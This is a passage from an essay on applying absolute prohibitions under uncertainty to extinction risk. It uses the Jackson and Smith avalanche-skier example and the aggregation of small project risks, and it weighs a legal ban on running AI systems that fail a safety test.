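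Such a threshold makes the bar workable but creates a problem that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to set off a deadly avalanche. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him, and may do so only if the skier means to kill. Suppose the rule allows the shot when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. If there are two such skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, the bystander may shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

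The same happens with dangerous projects. If the state permits any project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, 1,000 independent projects a year create a total annual risk of about one in a thousand, which is as much as the example rule removes. A regulator could limit the total risk instead, but she would then have to compare the projects' benefits to decide how to divide the permitted risk among them.

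A government could instead require whichever option makes extinction least likely, but that rule would no longer prohibit risking extinction, because it would permit a 0.9% risk when the alternative is 1.0%.

For AI, a ban on a specific act seems more practical. Parliament could forbid anyone to run a system that has failed a particular safety test. Every developer could obey by leaving the system switched off, and no judge would have to estimate the chance of extinction. The ban would not cover lethal systems that pass the test, which make up nine in ten lethal systems under the example rule's numbers.
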